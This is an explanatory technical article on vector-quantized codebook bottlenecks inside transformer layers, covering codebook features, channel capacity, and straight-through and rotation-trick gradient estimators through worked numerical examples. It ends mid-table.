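# Vector-quantized codebook bottlenecks inside transformer layers

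## What is a codebook bottleneck, and why would anyone put one inside a transformer?

A codebook bottleneck is a step inside a neural network that replaces a vector of numbers with the nearest match in a learned list of vectors, or with the sum of a few near matches. The list is the codebook, and each vector in it is a code. The rest of the network receives only the chosen codes in place of the original vector. Engineers developed the technique, called vector quantization, to compress speech and images. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) put a codebook in the middle of a network that models images and sound. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) put codebooks inside the layers of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

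Tamkin's group wanted a model whose internal state people could read and control. Other researchers have used codebook bottlenecks to help networks handle data unlike their training data, which doesn't require anyone to understand the codes.

### Transformers and how their predictions are scored

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then adds to that vector step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: for each token, it is the sum of the embedding and of everything that the layers so far have output. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.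 In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), with the token's index left out,

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $f^{l}$ is the output of its MLP block. Because layers add and do not overwrite, information from an early layer stays available to all later ones unless some layer cancels it.

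Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives a weight to every token up to that point, mixes information from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. It expands the vector, typically to four times the width of the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, and projects the result back down. Each number in the expanded vector is called a neuron.

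An activation is the vector that a head or an MLP block outputs for one token, and $N$ is its width, the number of entries in it. The residual stream can have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A single head works in a much smaller space, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the model's loss is the average over a text of $n$ tokens:

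$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. A token adds 0 to the total loss if the model gave it probability one, and 0.69 if the model gave it probability one half. Perplexity, which is easier to picture, is the exponential of the average loss, $e^{L}$. The largest model that Tamkin and colleagues used, with 410 million parameters, had a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia articles before they added any codebooks. Its perplexity was $e^{2.41} \approx 11.1$, so on average it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eleven equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales, and a rise of 0.1 in the loss always multiplies perplexity by about 1.1.

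### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can study what a network represents by looking at which inputs excite each neuron. This works well in some vision models, where they have found neurons that respond to curves and little else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons in those models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and the tokens of programming languages.

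The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not confident in any of them. There may be many more useful features than neurons, but a network can still represent them all by giving each feature a direction in activation space, if the directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

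Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained a network to pass five features of differing importance through just two numbers, and varied how often the features were present. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own axis and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Packing features together this way causes interference, because an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the network can filter out most of the noise. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. Still, if superposition is common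 in language models, examining neurons one at a time won't produce a clean inventory of features, because the features do not line up with individual neurons.

Tamkin and colleagues also object that activations are continuous, so no feature is ever entirely off and a researcher has to decide what a faint response means. They compare this unfavourably with ordinary software, in which programmers try to keep separate concerns in separate places. They proposed imposing some of that separation on the network with a technique from signal processing.

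### From signal compression to the VQ-VAE

Sending speech over a digital line requires converting a stream of continuous measurements into bits. The simplest way is to round each measurement separately. A vector quantizer instead treats a block of consecutive measurements as one vector and finds the closest entry in a list that sender and receiver both hold. The sender transmits only the entry's position in the list, and the receiver looks it up. Robert Gray's survey *Vector Quantization* (1984), the usual reference, calls the list the codebook and its entries codewords. A codebook with $M$ entries needs $\log_2 M$ bits per block. With 16 entries and blocks of eight measurements, that is four bits per block, or half a bit per measurement, whereas rounding measurements one at a time takes at least one bit each.

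Information theory had long implied that coding vectors beats coding single numbers, but it did not show how to construct a good codebook. Gray dates the change to the late 1970s, when engineers found that a simple iterative method for designing scalar quantizers extended to vectors. The designer adjusts the codebook to minimise the average distortion over a long sample of real data, where distortion is commonly the squared distance between each block and its replacement. Gray advised then testing the codebook on fresh data from the same source, and suspecting that the sample was too short if the codebook did noticeably worse. Machine-learning researchers follow a similar procedure today. By 1984, engineers had used this codebook design method to build speech coders of good quality at 800 bits per second.

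Van den Oord and colleagues applied the idea to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. The half before the middle is the encoder, and the half after it is the decoder. In their model, the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), a lookup replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest code, and the decoder works from the codes alone. Unlike in Gray's compression systems, the encoder, decoder and codebook all train together, so the encoder can learn to produce vectors that the codebook captures well. Picking the nearest code has no gradient to train on, so van den Oord and colleagues copied the gradient across the lookup unchanged, a method called the straight-through estimator.

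The bottleneck hurt image quality less than one might expect. With 512 codes, the VQ-VAE reduced a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels to a 32-by-32 grid of codes, about 43 times fewer bits, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. On a standard set of small images it needed 4.67 bits per dimension, against 4.51 for a comparable autoencoder with a continuous middle layer (lower is better). Van den Oord and colleagues also trained a VQ-VAE on recordings of 109 speakers, with a middle layer 64 times smaller than the waveform. The reconstructed recordings kept the words, but the waveform was quite different and the intonation had changed. The network was trained without labels for words or phonemes, which suggests that compression led it to keep the content and discard much of the delivery.

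### Codebooks inside a language model

The VQ-VAE has its codebook at one point, between the two halves of a network trained to copy its input. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks throughout networks trained for other tasks. For their natural language experiments, they took pretrained transformers, inserted a codebook after every attention head or every MLP block, and continued training the whole model to predict the next token. Each codebook compares the activation with all $C$ codes, selects the $k$ most similar, and passes on their sum. The sum is unweighted, so each code is either included or not. In the main Wikipedia model, $k$ was 8 and $C$ defaulted to 10,000. That model had 24 layers of 16 heads and one codebook per head, for a total of 384 codebooks.

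They calculate that choosing eight codes from 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, while a vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers conveys 16,384. This overstates the reduction for attention heads, because each of the 16 heads in a layer can pass 91 bits, for a total of about 1,456. That is still roughly an elevenfold reduction, and it applies at every layer.

Part of the model stays continuous. A codebook quantizes what an attention head or MLP block adds to the residual stream, but not the stream itself, and leaving the stream unquantized helps deep networks to train. Token embeddings therefore never pass through a codebook. MLP outputs don't either in models with codebooks only on their attention heads, such as the two language models that Tamkin and colleagues analysed most closely. Their phrase "sparse and discrete hidden states" describes only the parts of a network that have codebooks.

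Researchers put codebooks inside transformers in the hope of getting hidden states that people can list, search and control. Because a codebook is finite, they can list every state that a given head can contribute. They can also find all the tokens in a dataset that activate a particular code. If these cluster around words such as "candle", "matches" and "lighters", the code probably has to do with fire. Researchers can test this by activating the code while the model generates text and checking whether fire appears in the output. The codebook can also have many more codes than the activation has dimensions, so features in superposition could each get their own code. Training doesn't guarantee this, and experiments are needed to determine whether the codes match anything a person would recognise.

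The other motive for a bottleneck is to help the network generalise by narrowing the channel between its parts. If one part can send another any vector, the receiving part may come to depend on accidental details of the training data and fail when those details change. If the sender must pick from a fixed list of codes, many slightly different inputs produce the same message, so the receiving part keeps getting messages it met in training. Two designs use this idea. In discrete communication, the modules of a network exchange only codes. In a key-value bottleneck, each code has a key that the network matches against the input and a value that it passes on. In the VQ-VAE's speech experiment, the network discarded a good deal of incidental detail. This supports the idea but falls well short of proving it, because the experiment did not test unfamiliar kinds of data. A channel this narrow can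 also discard information that a new task needs.

The two purposes call for different evidence. A codebook meant for interpretation fails if people cannot make sense of its codes, or if the model becomes much worse at predicting text. One meant for generalisation succeeds if the network performs better when the data shift, even if nobody can interpret its codes.

### Reading a finished model or building a new one

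Anyone who wants to see inside a language model today is more likely to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) than a codebook bottleneck. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, each with a continuous strength. Its middle layer is wider than the activation, but training pushes most of that layer towards zero on any given input, so only a few directions are used at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and notes that by mid-2024 it had been applied to models with billions of parameters.

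Researchers normally train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a frozen model, where it approximately describes the model's computation without changing it. A codebook bottleneck is part of the model, and every prediction depends on its codes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes post-hoc from intrinsic methods. Post-hoc methods analyse a finished model and leave some gap between the explanation and the real computation. Intrinsic methods build interpretable parts into the computation, so changing those parts directly changes the output. The paper classes codebook features as intrinsic, but notes that the published results come from fairly small models and few tasks.

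Fine-tuning a model with codebooks changes the model being studied. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that afterwards "we are interpreting a new network rather than the original one", and that the new one often predicts slightly less well. When they instead froze the Wikipedia model and trained only the codebooks to reconstruct its activations, much as an SAE would, it predicted 28% of next tokens correctly, against 46% when the model was fine-tuned too. They did not tune each variant exhaustively, so the exact difference may be unreliable, but it is large enough to suggest that a model has to adapt to a bottleneck this tight. The codebook version therefore gives only indirect evidence about what an existing model is doing. This is not a problem for someone willing to deploy the codebook version itself, provided that it performs well enough.

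## How does a layer replace its activation with a few codes?

In the models of Tamkin and colleagues, a codebook maps each activation of width $N$ to one vector of the same width, so the surrounding layers need no new parts. The codebook normalises the activation before comparing it with the codes.

### From activation to codes

The normalising step is layer norm, a standard operation in transformers that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Tamkin's group found that it made the codebook models more accurate and their training more stable. The codebook then computes the cosine similarity between the normalised activation $a$ and each of its $C$ codes:

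$$\cos(a, c_i) = \frac{a\cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Let $S$ be the set of the $k$ codes with the highest cosines. The output is their sum:

$$\hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

In the experiments, $k$ was typically less than 1% of $C$. Because the sum is unweighted, the weakest match among the $k$ chosen codes adds its full vector, just as the best match does.

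In a small example, the activation is $(3, 1)$, the codebook has four codes, and $k = 2$. The example omits layer norm because it would turn almost any vector of two numbers into $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$.

| Code | Cosine with (3, 1) | In $S$? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | yes |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.82 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.32 | no |
| (−1, 0) | −0.95 | no |

The output is $(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)$. It differs from the activation by 1.4 in the first entry and 0.2 in the second, so the mean squared error is $(1.96 + 0.04)/2 = 1.0$. Almost all of the error is in the length, which is 1.79 for the output and 3.16 for the activation. Their directions nearly match, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. An activation of $(6, 2)$ would select the same two codes and produce the same output, because cosine similarity ignores length.

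With $k = 1$ the output would be $(1, 0)$, which is worse on both counts, with a cosine of 0.95 and an error of 2.5. With $k = 3$ the codebook would also have to add $(0, 1)$, giving an output of $(1.6, 1.8)$. The cosine would fall to 0.87 and the error would rise to 1.3. More codes do not always give a better match, because the rule ranks each code separately against the activation without comparing their sum to it. Training can arrange the codes so that their sums match activations well, but $k$ stays the same for every token, however complicated its activation is. Tamkin and colleagues raise the possibility of letting $k$ vary with the input, though to address a different problem, single codes standing for several features.

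Trained codebooks also shorten vectors. The Hugging Face page for *tinystories_1layer_attn_mlp_C10k_k16*, a small codebook model, lists a length of 32.0 for the vectors entering the codebook and 19.4 for those leaving it. The vectors enter with length 32 because layer norm gives every vector of $N$ entries the length $\sqrt{N}$, and 32 is the square root of 1,024. Layer norm therefore removes differences in length between activations before the codebook compares them with its codes. The length lost in the codebook is closer to a common scale factor, which later weights can partly undo.

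Averaging probably explains some of the shrinkage. One code has to represent many activations that point in slightly different directions, and the average of such vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. Preserving the length does not seem to matter much for prediction. Another codebook version of the same base model, also on Hugging Face, shortens its vectors further, to 15.1, yet has a lower loss (1.90 against 2.13). This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two models, both sparsely documented.

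### Where the codebooks sit

The 410-million-parameter model has a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide and 16 heads per layer, so each head works with vectors of 64 numbers. A matrix then projects each head's vector up to the full width before the layer adds it to the stream. Tamkin and colleagues put the codebook just before that projection, which makes an attention code 64 numbers long. An MLP block gets one codebook, after the block and just before the addition to the stream, and its codes are 1,024 numbers long. With codebooks in both places, and the token's index left out as before, the update for layer $l$ becomes

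$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + \sum_{j} W^{l,j}\,\hat z^{\,l,j} + \hat f^{\,l}$$

where $\hat z^{\,l,j}$ is the sum of codes from head $j$, $W^{l,j}$ is that head's projection matrix and $\hat f^{\,l}$ is the sum of codes from the MLP block. In a model with codebooks only on its heads, the last term is the ordinary continuous MLP output.

The projection is linear, so projecting the sum of the codes gives the same result as summing their projections. Each attention code therefore adds the same vector to the residual stream whenever the head uses it, regardless of the other seven codes. Computing that vector once shows what the code does to the stream.

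The term $h^{l-1}$ has no hat because both positions leave the stream continuous, which helps deep networks to train. If a codebook replaced the stream itself after every layer, the last of 24 layers would receive only the information preserved through 23 quantizations, and even the identity of the current token could be lost. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, the group's software includes a component that applies a codebook to the output of a whole transformer layer, but the published language models use the two positions that leave the stream continuous.

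### Two losses

Tamkin and colleagues train the codebooks and the rest of the network together, on a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \text{MSE}\big(\hat a,\ \text{stop-gradient}(a)\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the next-token loss the model was originally trained on. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$ is a reconstruction loss, the mean squared error between the codebook's input and output. $\lambda$ is set to 1. The choice of codes has no gradient, so training uses the straight-through estimator to backpropagate through it.

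The second loss is necessary because the codebook selects codes by cosine similarity, which ignores their size. Suppose that during training the code $(1, 0)$ in the example grew to $(10, 0)$. Its cosine with the activation would still be 0.95, so the codebook would choose it as often as before, but the output would be $(10.6, 0.8)$ and the mean squared error would be 28.9. A rule that picked the nearest code would stop choosing it once it grew too large. Tamkin and colleagues report that their codes often did grow and made training unstable, so they added the reconstruction loss to keep the codes near the activations they replace.

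In the example, the gradient of this loss with respect to each of the two chosen codes is $\hat a - a = (-1.4, -0.2)$. One step of plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves both codes by $(0.14, 0.02)$, to $(1.14, 0.02)$ and $(0.74, 0.82)$. Their sum becomes $(1.88, 0.84)$, and the error falls from 1.0 to 0.64, mostly because the output is longer. The two codes outside $S$ do not change.

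"Stop-gradient" means that training treats $a$ as a fixed target. Without it, the network could also reduce the reconstruction loss by making its activations easier to reconstruct, even if that made them less useful for predicting text. Tamkin and colleagues found that the stop-gradient was important to avoid damaging the model's abilities. Gradients from the language-model loss still reach the whole network, so the layers adapt to the codebooks, but only in ways that help prediction.

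### The training recipe

Starting from a pretrained model took less computation than training from scratch. For English text, the group used a one-layer model with 21 million parameters trained on children's stories, and the 410-million-parameter model from the Pythia series, which other researchers had trained on the Pile, a large general collection of text. They also trained small four-layer transformers on TokFSM, a dataset of artificial sequences generated by a machine that moves among 100 numbered states.

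| Setting | Codebook size $C$ | Values of $k$ | Training steps | Sequences per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokFSM, 4 layers | 2,000 to 20,000 | 1 to 128 | 20,000 | 512 |
| Children's stories, 1 layer | 10,000 | 8 on heads, 100 on MLP | 100,000 | 96 |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | 10,000 by default | 8 or 64 on heads, 100 on MLP | 20,000 | 24 |

For the language models, the learning rate rose to a peak over the first 5% of training, by default 0.0005, and then fell steadily to zero. The Wikipedia sequences were 1,024 tokens long, so fine-tuning covered up to about 490 million token positions. Most runs used one to four A100 graphics processors. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, and starting the codes at the centres of clusters of real activations are both common additions, but neither helped.

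The codebooks are large. In the Wikipedia model, each of the 384 attention codebooks has 10,000 codes of 64 numbers. Together they contain about 246 million learned numbers, which is 60% of the size of the model they were added to. Codebooks on the 24 MLP blocks come to the same total, since there are a sixteenth as many of them and each code is 16 times as long.

### Grouped codebooks

MLP blocks were harder to quantize than attention heads, and raising $k$ on them brought diminishing returns. Tamkin and colleagues got better results by splitting the MLP activation into 16 equal segments and training a smaller codebook on each, with $k = 64$. An activation of 1,024 numbers gives segments of 64 numbers each. The codebook layer applies the steps above to each segment separately, then concatenates the 16 results.

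In a toy example with $G = 2$, the activation $(3, 1, 0, 2)$ splits into the segments $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$. Suppose both segments have the four codes from the earlier example, and $k = 2$ again. The first segment becomes $(1.6, 0.8)$, as before. The second segment's best matches are $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which sum to $(0.6, 1.8)$. Concatenating the two results gives the output $(1.6, 0.8, 0.6, 1.8)$.

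Splitting the activation into segments gives more possible outputs for the same storage. Each segment can use any of 6 pairs of codes, so two segments have 36 possible outputs, and their codebooks store 16 numbers in total. An ungrouped codebook with the same storage would hold four codes of four numbers each and have only 6 possible outputs. Each further segment with the same size and number of codes multiplies this advantage by 6.

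The method derives from product quantization, which Hervé Jégou, Matthijs Douze and Cordelia Schmid developed for finding nearest neighbours in large collections of vectors. Product quantization also uses a separate codebook for each segment and joins the results. Summing several codes has a precedent in composite quantization, which adds one vector from each of several codebooks. Codebook features instead add $k$ vectors from a single codebook. The grouped MLP layer combines splitting into segments with summing codes.

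Attention codebooks already had this structure. The outputs of 16 heads are concatenated into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and each head's 64 numbers have their own codebook. The group's software uses the same component for attention and MLP outputs, applying separate codebooks to different parts of a vector. The boundaries between heads are natural places to divide an attention vector, but an MLP output has no such boundaries, and a feature whose direction spreads over all 1,024 entries is split across 16 codebooks. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for better predictions, but it makes a single code harder to connect with a single concept.

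The grouped version also used a learning rate ten times higher for the codebooks than for the rest of the network, which made training more stable and raised accuracy by 4–5%. The other models used one rate throughout, so the improvement in the MLP results reflects the higher codebook rate as well as the grouping.

### How much can pass through

Because the sum has no weights, a codebook's output depends only on which $k$ of the $C$ codes are in the set, in no particular order. There are "$C$ choose $k$" such sets, and it takes the base-2 logarithm of that number, rounded up, to specify one of them in bits. Tamkin and colleagues call this the channel capacity:

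$$\text{bits} = \left\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad \binom{C}{k} = \frac{C!}{k!\,(C-k)!}$$

Identifying one code out of 10,000 takes 14 bits, since $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$. There are about $10^{32}$ ways to pick eight different codes in order. Each set of eight accounts for $8! = 40{,}320$ of these, so there are about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ sets, and identifying one takes 91 bits. Identifying a set of a hundred codes takes 804 bits.

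| What the layer passes on | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 |
| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 |
| 1 code from 10,000 | 14 |

Leaving out the weights more than halves the number of bits needed, because a 16-bit weight for each of the eight codes would take 128 bits, more than the choice of codes takes.

The models with $k = 8$ have their codebooks on attention heads, where each codebook replaces only 64 numbers and cuts their information content elevenfold, as calculated earlier. An MLP codebook with $k = 100$ replaces all 1,024 numbers and cuts their information content about twentyfold. In their summary of the work, Tamkin and colleagues give a factor of more than 100. Replacing all 1,024 numbers with eight codes would give a factor of 180, but the codebooks with $k = 8$ each replace only 64.

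The bottleneck is much weaker in the grouped MLP model, which has $16 \times 64 = 1{,}024$ codes active for every token, as many as the activation has numbers. Its capacity would be about 5,400 bits if each segment's codebook had 1,000 codes and about 8,900 bits with 10,000 codes, both above the 4,096 bits of a 4-bit activation. The bottleneck is similarly weak in the Wikipedia model with $k = 64$ on its attention heads. With 10,000 codes, each head can pass about 555 bits, whereas its 64 numbers at 4 bits each would take only 256. Tamkin and colleagues' description of codebooks as transmitting much less than 4-bit activations holds for $k = 8$ on heads and $k = 100$ on MLP blocks, but not for these two models.

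All these figures are upper limits. A codebook reaches its capacity only if it uses every possible set of codes equally often, and real codebooks use some codes constantly and others never. The 16,384 bits measure the memory that the numbers occupy, and a trained network may not use all that precision. The ratio between two upper limits is a rough guide to how tight a bottleneck is, but it does not measure how much information a model has lost.

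The count also covers only one codebook handling one token. The Wikipedia model with $k = 8$ has 384 attention codebooks, which together can pass up to $384 \times 91 \approx 35{,}000$ bits per token. The MLP blocks and the stream in that model stay continuous, so nothing limits what a token's stream holds about the token itself. But only heads can move information between tokens, and every head ends in a codebook, so everything the stream at one position contains about earlier text arrived as codes, within the 35,000-bit limit.

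Each token has its own set of channels, so a passage of 1,024 tokens has 1,024 times the capacity of a single token. Heads in later layers can read from many earlier positions at once, so a fact that does not fit into eight codes at one position can be spread over several neighbouring tokens. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that their models do something like this, because some codes become active on a word next to the relevant one, such as "the" beside "quarrel".

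## How can a network be trained through a choice that has no gradient?

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. A codebook interrupts this because a tiny change in the vector $e$ that enters it usually doesn't change the code $q$ that replaces $e$. In the four-code example above, with $k = 1$, the activations $(3, 1)$, $(3.01, 1)$ and $(3, 1.4)$ all select the code $(1, 0)$. With the first entry at 3, the output stays at $(1, 0)$ until the second entry passes 1.5, where the activation becomes closer in direction to $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the output jumps to that code.

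The derivative of the output is therefore zero everywhere except on the boundaries between codes, where it does not exist. For any weight $w$ in the layers before the codebook, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q}\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial e}\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial w}$$

and the middle factor is zero, so the whole product is zero. Layers after the codebook train normally, while layers before it learn nothing from the loss. In SpeechBrain, a software library for speech processing, trying to differentiate the plain codebook lookup produces an error message that points the programmer to a straight-through version.

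### Copying the gradient across

The straight-through estimator, which Yoshua Bengio, Nicholas Léonard and Aaron Courville described in 2013, replaces the zero with the identity. Programmers usually implement it by rewriting the codebook's output as

$$\tilde q = e + \text{sg}(q - e)$$

where sg is the stop-gradient. When the network runs, $e$ cancels and the output is $q$. When gradients flow back, the first term has the identity as its derivative with respect to $e$ and the second has zero, so $\partial \tilde q/\partial e = I$. The vector $e$ receives exactly the gradient that arrived at $q$.

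A single step of this kind usually leaves the output unchanged. Over many steps, $e$ drifts in the direction in which moving $q$ would have lowered the loss, until $e$ crosses into the region of another code further in that direction or $q$ itself moves the same way.

The formula doesn't move $q$, however. The code appears only inside the stop-gradient, so the loss on the network's task sends it no gradient at all. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore trained the VQ-VAE with two extra terms:

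$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \|\text{sg}(e) - q\|^2 + \beta\,\|e - \text{sg}(q)\|^2$$

The first extra term, the codebook loss, pulls the chosen code towards the vector it replaces. The second, the commitment loss, pulls the vector towards its code, which keeps the encoder's outputs from changing faster than the codebook can follow. The VQ-VAE gave the commitment loss a weight $\beta$ of 0.25, so the codes move more than the vectors do. This is also the default in fairseq, Facebook's library for sequence models.

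For an input $e = (1, 0)$ and a code $q = (0.8, 0.6)$, the gradient of the codebook loss with respect to the code is $2(q - e) = (-0.4, 1.2)$, and the gradient of the commitment loss with respect to the input is $0.5(e - q) = (0.1, -0.3)$. A gradient step of size 0.05 moves the code to $(0.82, 0.54)$, a tenth of the way to the input's original position, and the input to $(0.995, 0.015)$, a fortieth of the way to the code's original position.

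Many implementations drop the codebook loss and set each code to a moving average of the vectors that chose it. For code $i$, training keeps a running count $n_i$ and a running sum $m_i$. If $B_i$ is the set of vectors in the current batch that chose the code, the updates are

$$n_i \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,n_i + \eta\,|B_i|, \qquad m_i \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,m_i + \eta \sum_{e \in B_i} e, \qquad c_i = \frac{m_i}{n_i}$$

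If a code gets the same number of vectors in every batch, this reduces to $c_i \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,c_i + \eta\,\bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average of those vectors. With $\eta = 0.1$, the code in the example again moves to $(0.82, 0.54)$. The moving average is plain gradient descent on the codebook loss, with a step size that doesn't depend on the optimiser used for the rest of the network.

In both versions, a code moves towards the encoder's output from the current step, but the same step also changes the encoder, so the target is already out of date. Chang, Qin and colleagues (2025) call this the one-step-behind update in *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization*. In a toy experiment with a fixed target, they found that the input and its code approached the target along a spiral. Smaller steps reduce the lag, and they conclude that the learning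 rate has to decay over training. Tamkin and colleagues used a decaying learning rate for their models on English text.

None of these rules updates a code that no input selects, so an unlucky code can stay unused for good.

### How wrong is the copied gradient?

The copied gradient depends on $e$ only through $q$, so every input in a code's region receives the same gradient, however far it is from the code. Suppose the loss is $x^2 + y^2$, with gradient $(2x, 2y)$. At the code $(1, 0)$ the gradient is $(2, 0)$. Two inputs in its region, $(1.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.9, -0.3)$, both receive $(2, 0)$, although the gradients at their own positions are $(2.4, 0.8)$ and $(1.8, -0.6)$. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, plot this effect for 16 codes, where a smooth field of gradients becomes a checkerboard of 16 patches, each with a single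 gradient.

The size of the discrepancy depends on how far the input lies from its code. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, show that if the loss is smooth near the code, the squared difference between the two gradients is at most proportional to $\|e - q\|^2$, because a smooth function's gradient can change only at a limited rate. In the example, the input $(1.2, 0.4)$ is at a squared distance of 0.2 from its code, and the squared difference between the gradients is 0.8. Training that brings inputs closer to their codes therefore also makes the straight-through estimator more accurate.

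This suggests computing the gradient at $e$. Fifty and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. The first uses the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, to estimate how the gradient changes between $q$ and $e$. The second runs the decoder again on $e$, skipping the codebook. They multiplied the loss from this second pass by a tiny constant such as $10^{-6}$, so that it barely affected the decoder, and scaled the encoder's gradients back up by the same factor.

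Replacing the straight-through estimator with the exact gradient or a Hessian approximation made the models worse. Fifty and colleagues trained VQ-VAEs with 8,192 codes on ImageNet photographs and measured r-FID, which compares the statistics of reconstructed images with those of the originals (lower is better). With codes chosen by ordinary distance, the straight-through estimator scored 19.0, the exact gradient 25.4 and the Hessian approximation 35.6. Fifty and colleagues suggest that the encoder trained as if it were part of an ordinary autoencoder, while the decoder trained on codes.

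The true gradient of the network as it runs is zero. The gradient at $e$ is that of a different network, one with no codebook, so it is misleading to treat it as the correct answer that the straight-through estimator misses. The estimator uses the gradient at $q$, which at least describes how the decoder responds to the input it actually receives. Such an estimator is a training rule, and we can judge it only by the networks it produces.

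Fang and colleagues argue that quantization error is the main thing for a quantizer to minimise. The failed repairs fit poorly with that view. When Fifty and colleagues chose codes by cosine similarity, training with the exact gradient gave a lower quantization error than the straight-through estimator (0.000036 against 0.00012) but a worse r-FID (28.2 against 26.0). A point made by Fang and colleagues may explain this. Halving the length of every vector and every code cuts the squared error to a quarter without making the quantization more faithful, so errors from separately trained networks are comparable only if their vectors have similar scales. In codebook features, layer norm prevents the network from reducing its error by shrinking its vectors.

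### Rotating the gradient

Fifty and colleagues kept the gradient from $q$ but changed how it travels to $e$. The straight-through estimator preserves the gradient's direction. Their method, the rotation trick, preserves the angle between the gradient and the vector it acts on. It writes the codebook's output as a rotation and rescaling of the input:

$$\tilde q = \text{sg}\!\left[\frac{\|q\|}{\|e\|}\,R\right] e$$

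Here $R$ is the rotation that turns $e$ to point along $q$. The output is still exactly $q$. In the backward pass, the gradient at $e$ is the gradient at $q$ multiplied by $\|q\|/\|e\|$ and by the transpose of $R$, which rotates it back. With $\hat e$ and $\hat q$ for the two vectors scaled to length 1, the rotation is

$$R = I - 2rr^{\top} + 2\hat q\hat e^{\top}, \qquad r = \frac{\hat e + \hat q}{\|\hat e + \hat q\|}$$

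For $e = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0.8, 0.6)$, both of length 1, the formula gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradient at $q$ is $(0, 1)$. The straight-through estimator passes back the same vector, which is perpendicular to $e$ even though it was not perpendicular to $q$. The rotation trick passes back $(0.6, 0.8)$, which makes the same angle with $e$ as the original gradient makes with $q$ (the cosine is 0.6 in both cases).

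Keeping the angle helps when several inputs share a code. If a second input lies at $(0.28, 0.96)$, as far from $q$ as the first but on the other side, the two inputs are 1.2 apart. When the update at $q$ is a step of 0.1 straight outwards, the straight-through estimator moves both inputs by $(0.08, 0.06)$, so they stay 1.2 apart. The rotation trick moves each input outwards along its own direction, which increases the distance to 1.32. With an inward step of the same size, it reduces the distance to 1.08. Outward steps can therefore push inputs at the edge of a region into a neighbouring one, where they may bring an unused code into use. Inward steps gather inputs around their code, which lowers quantization error.

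Fifty and colleagues tested this in 11 settings, changing only the backward pass. The table gives most of the image results, all on ImageNet. A VQGAN is a VQ-VAE also trained against a second network that tries to tell reconstructions from real images, and a ViT-VQGAN is a VQGAN built from transformers. "Codes in use" is the share of the codebook that a batch of data selects.

| Model | Codes | r-FID, straight-through | r-FID, rotation | Codes in use, straight-through | Codes in use, rotation |
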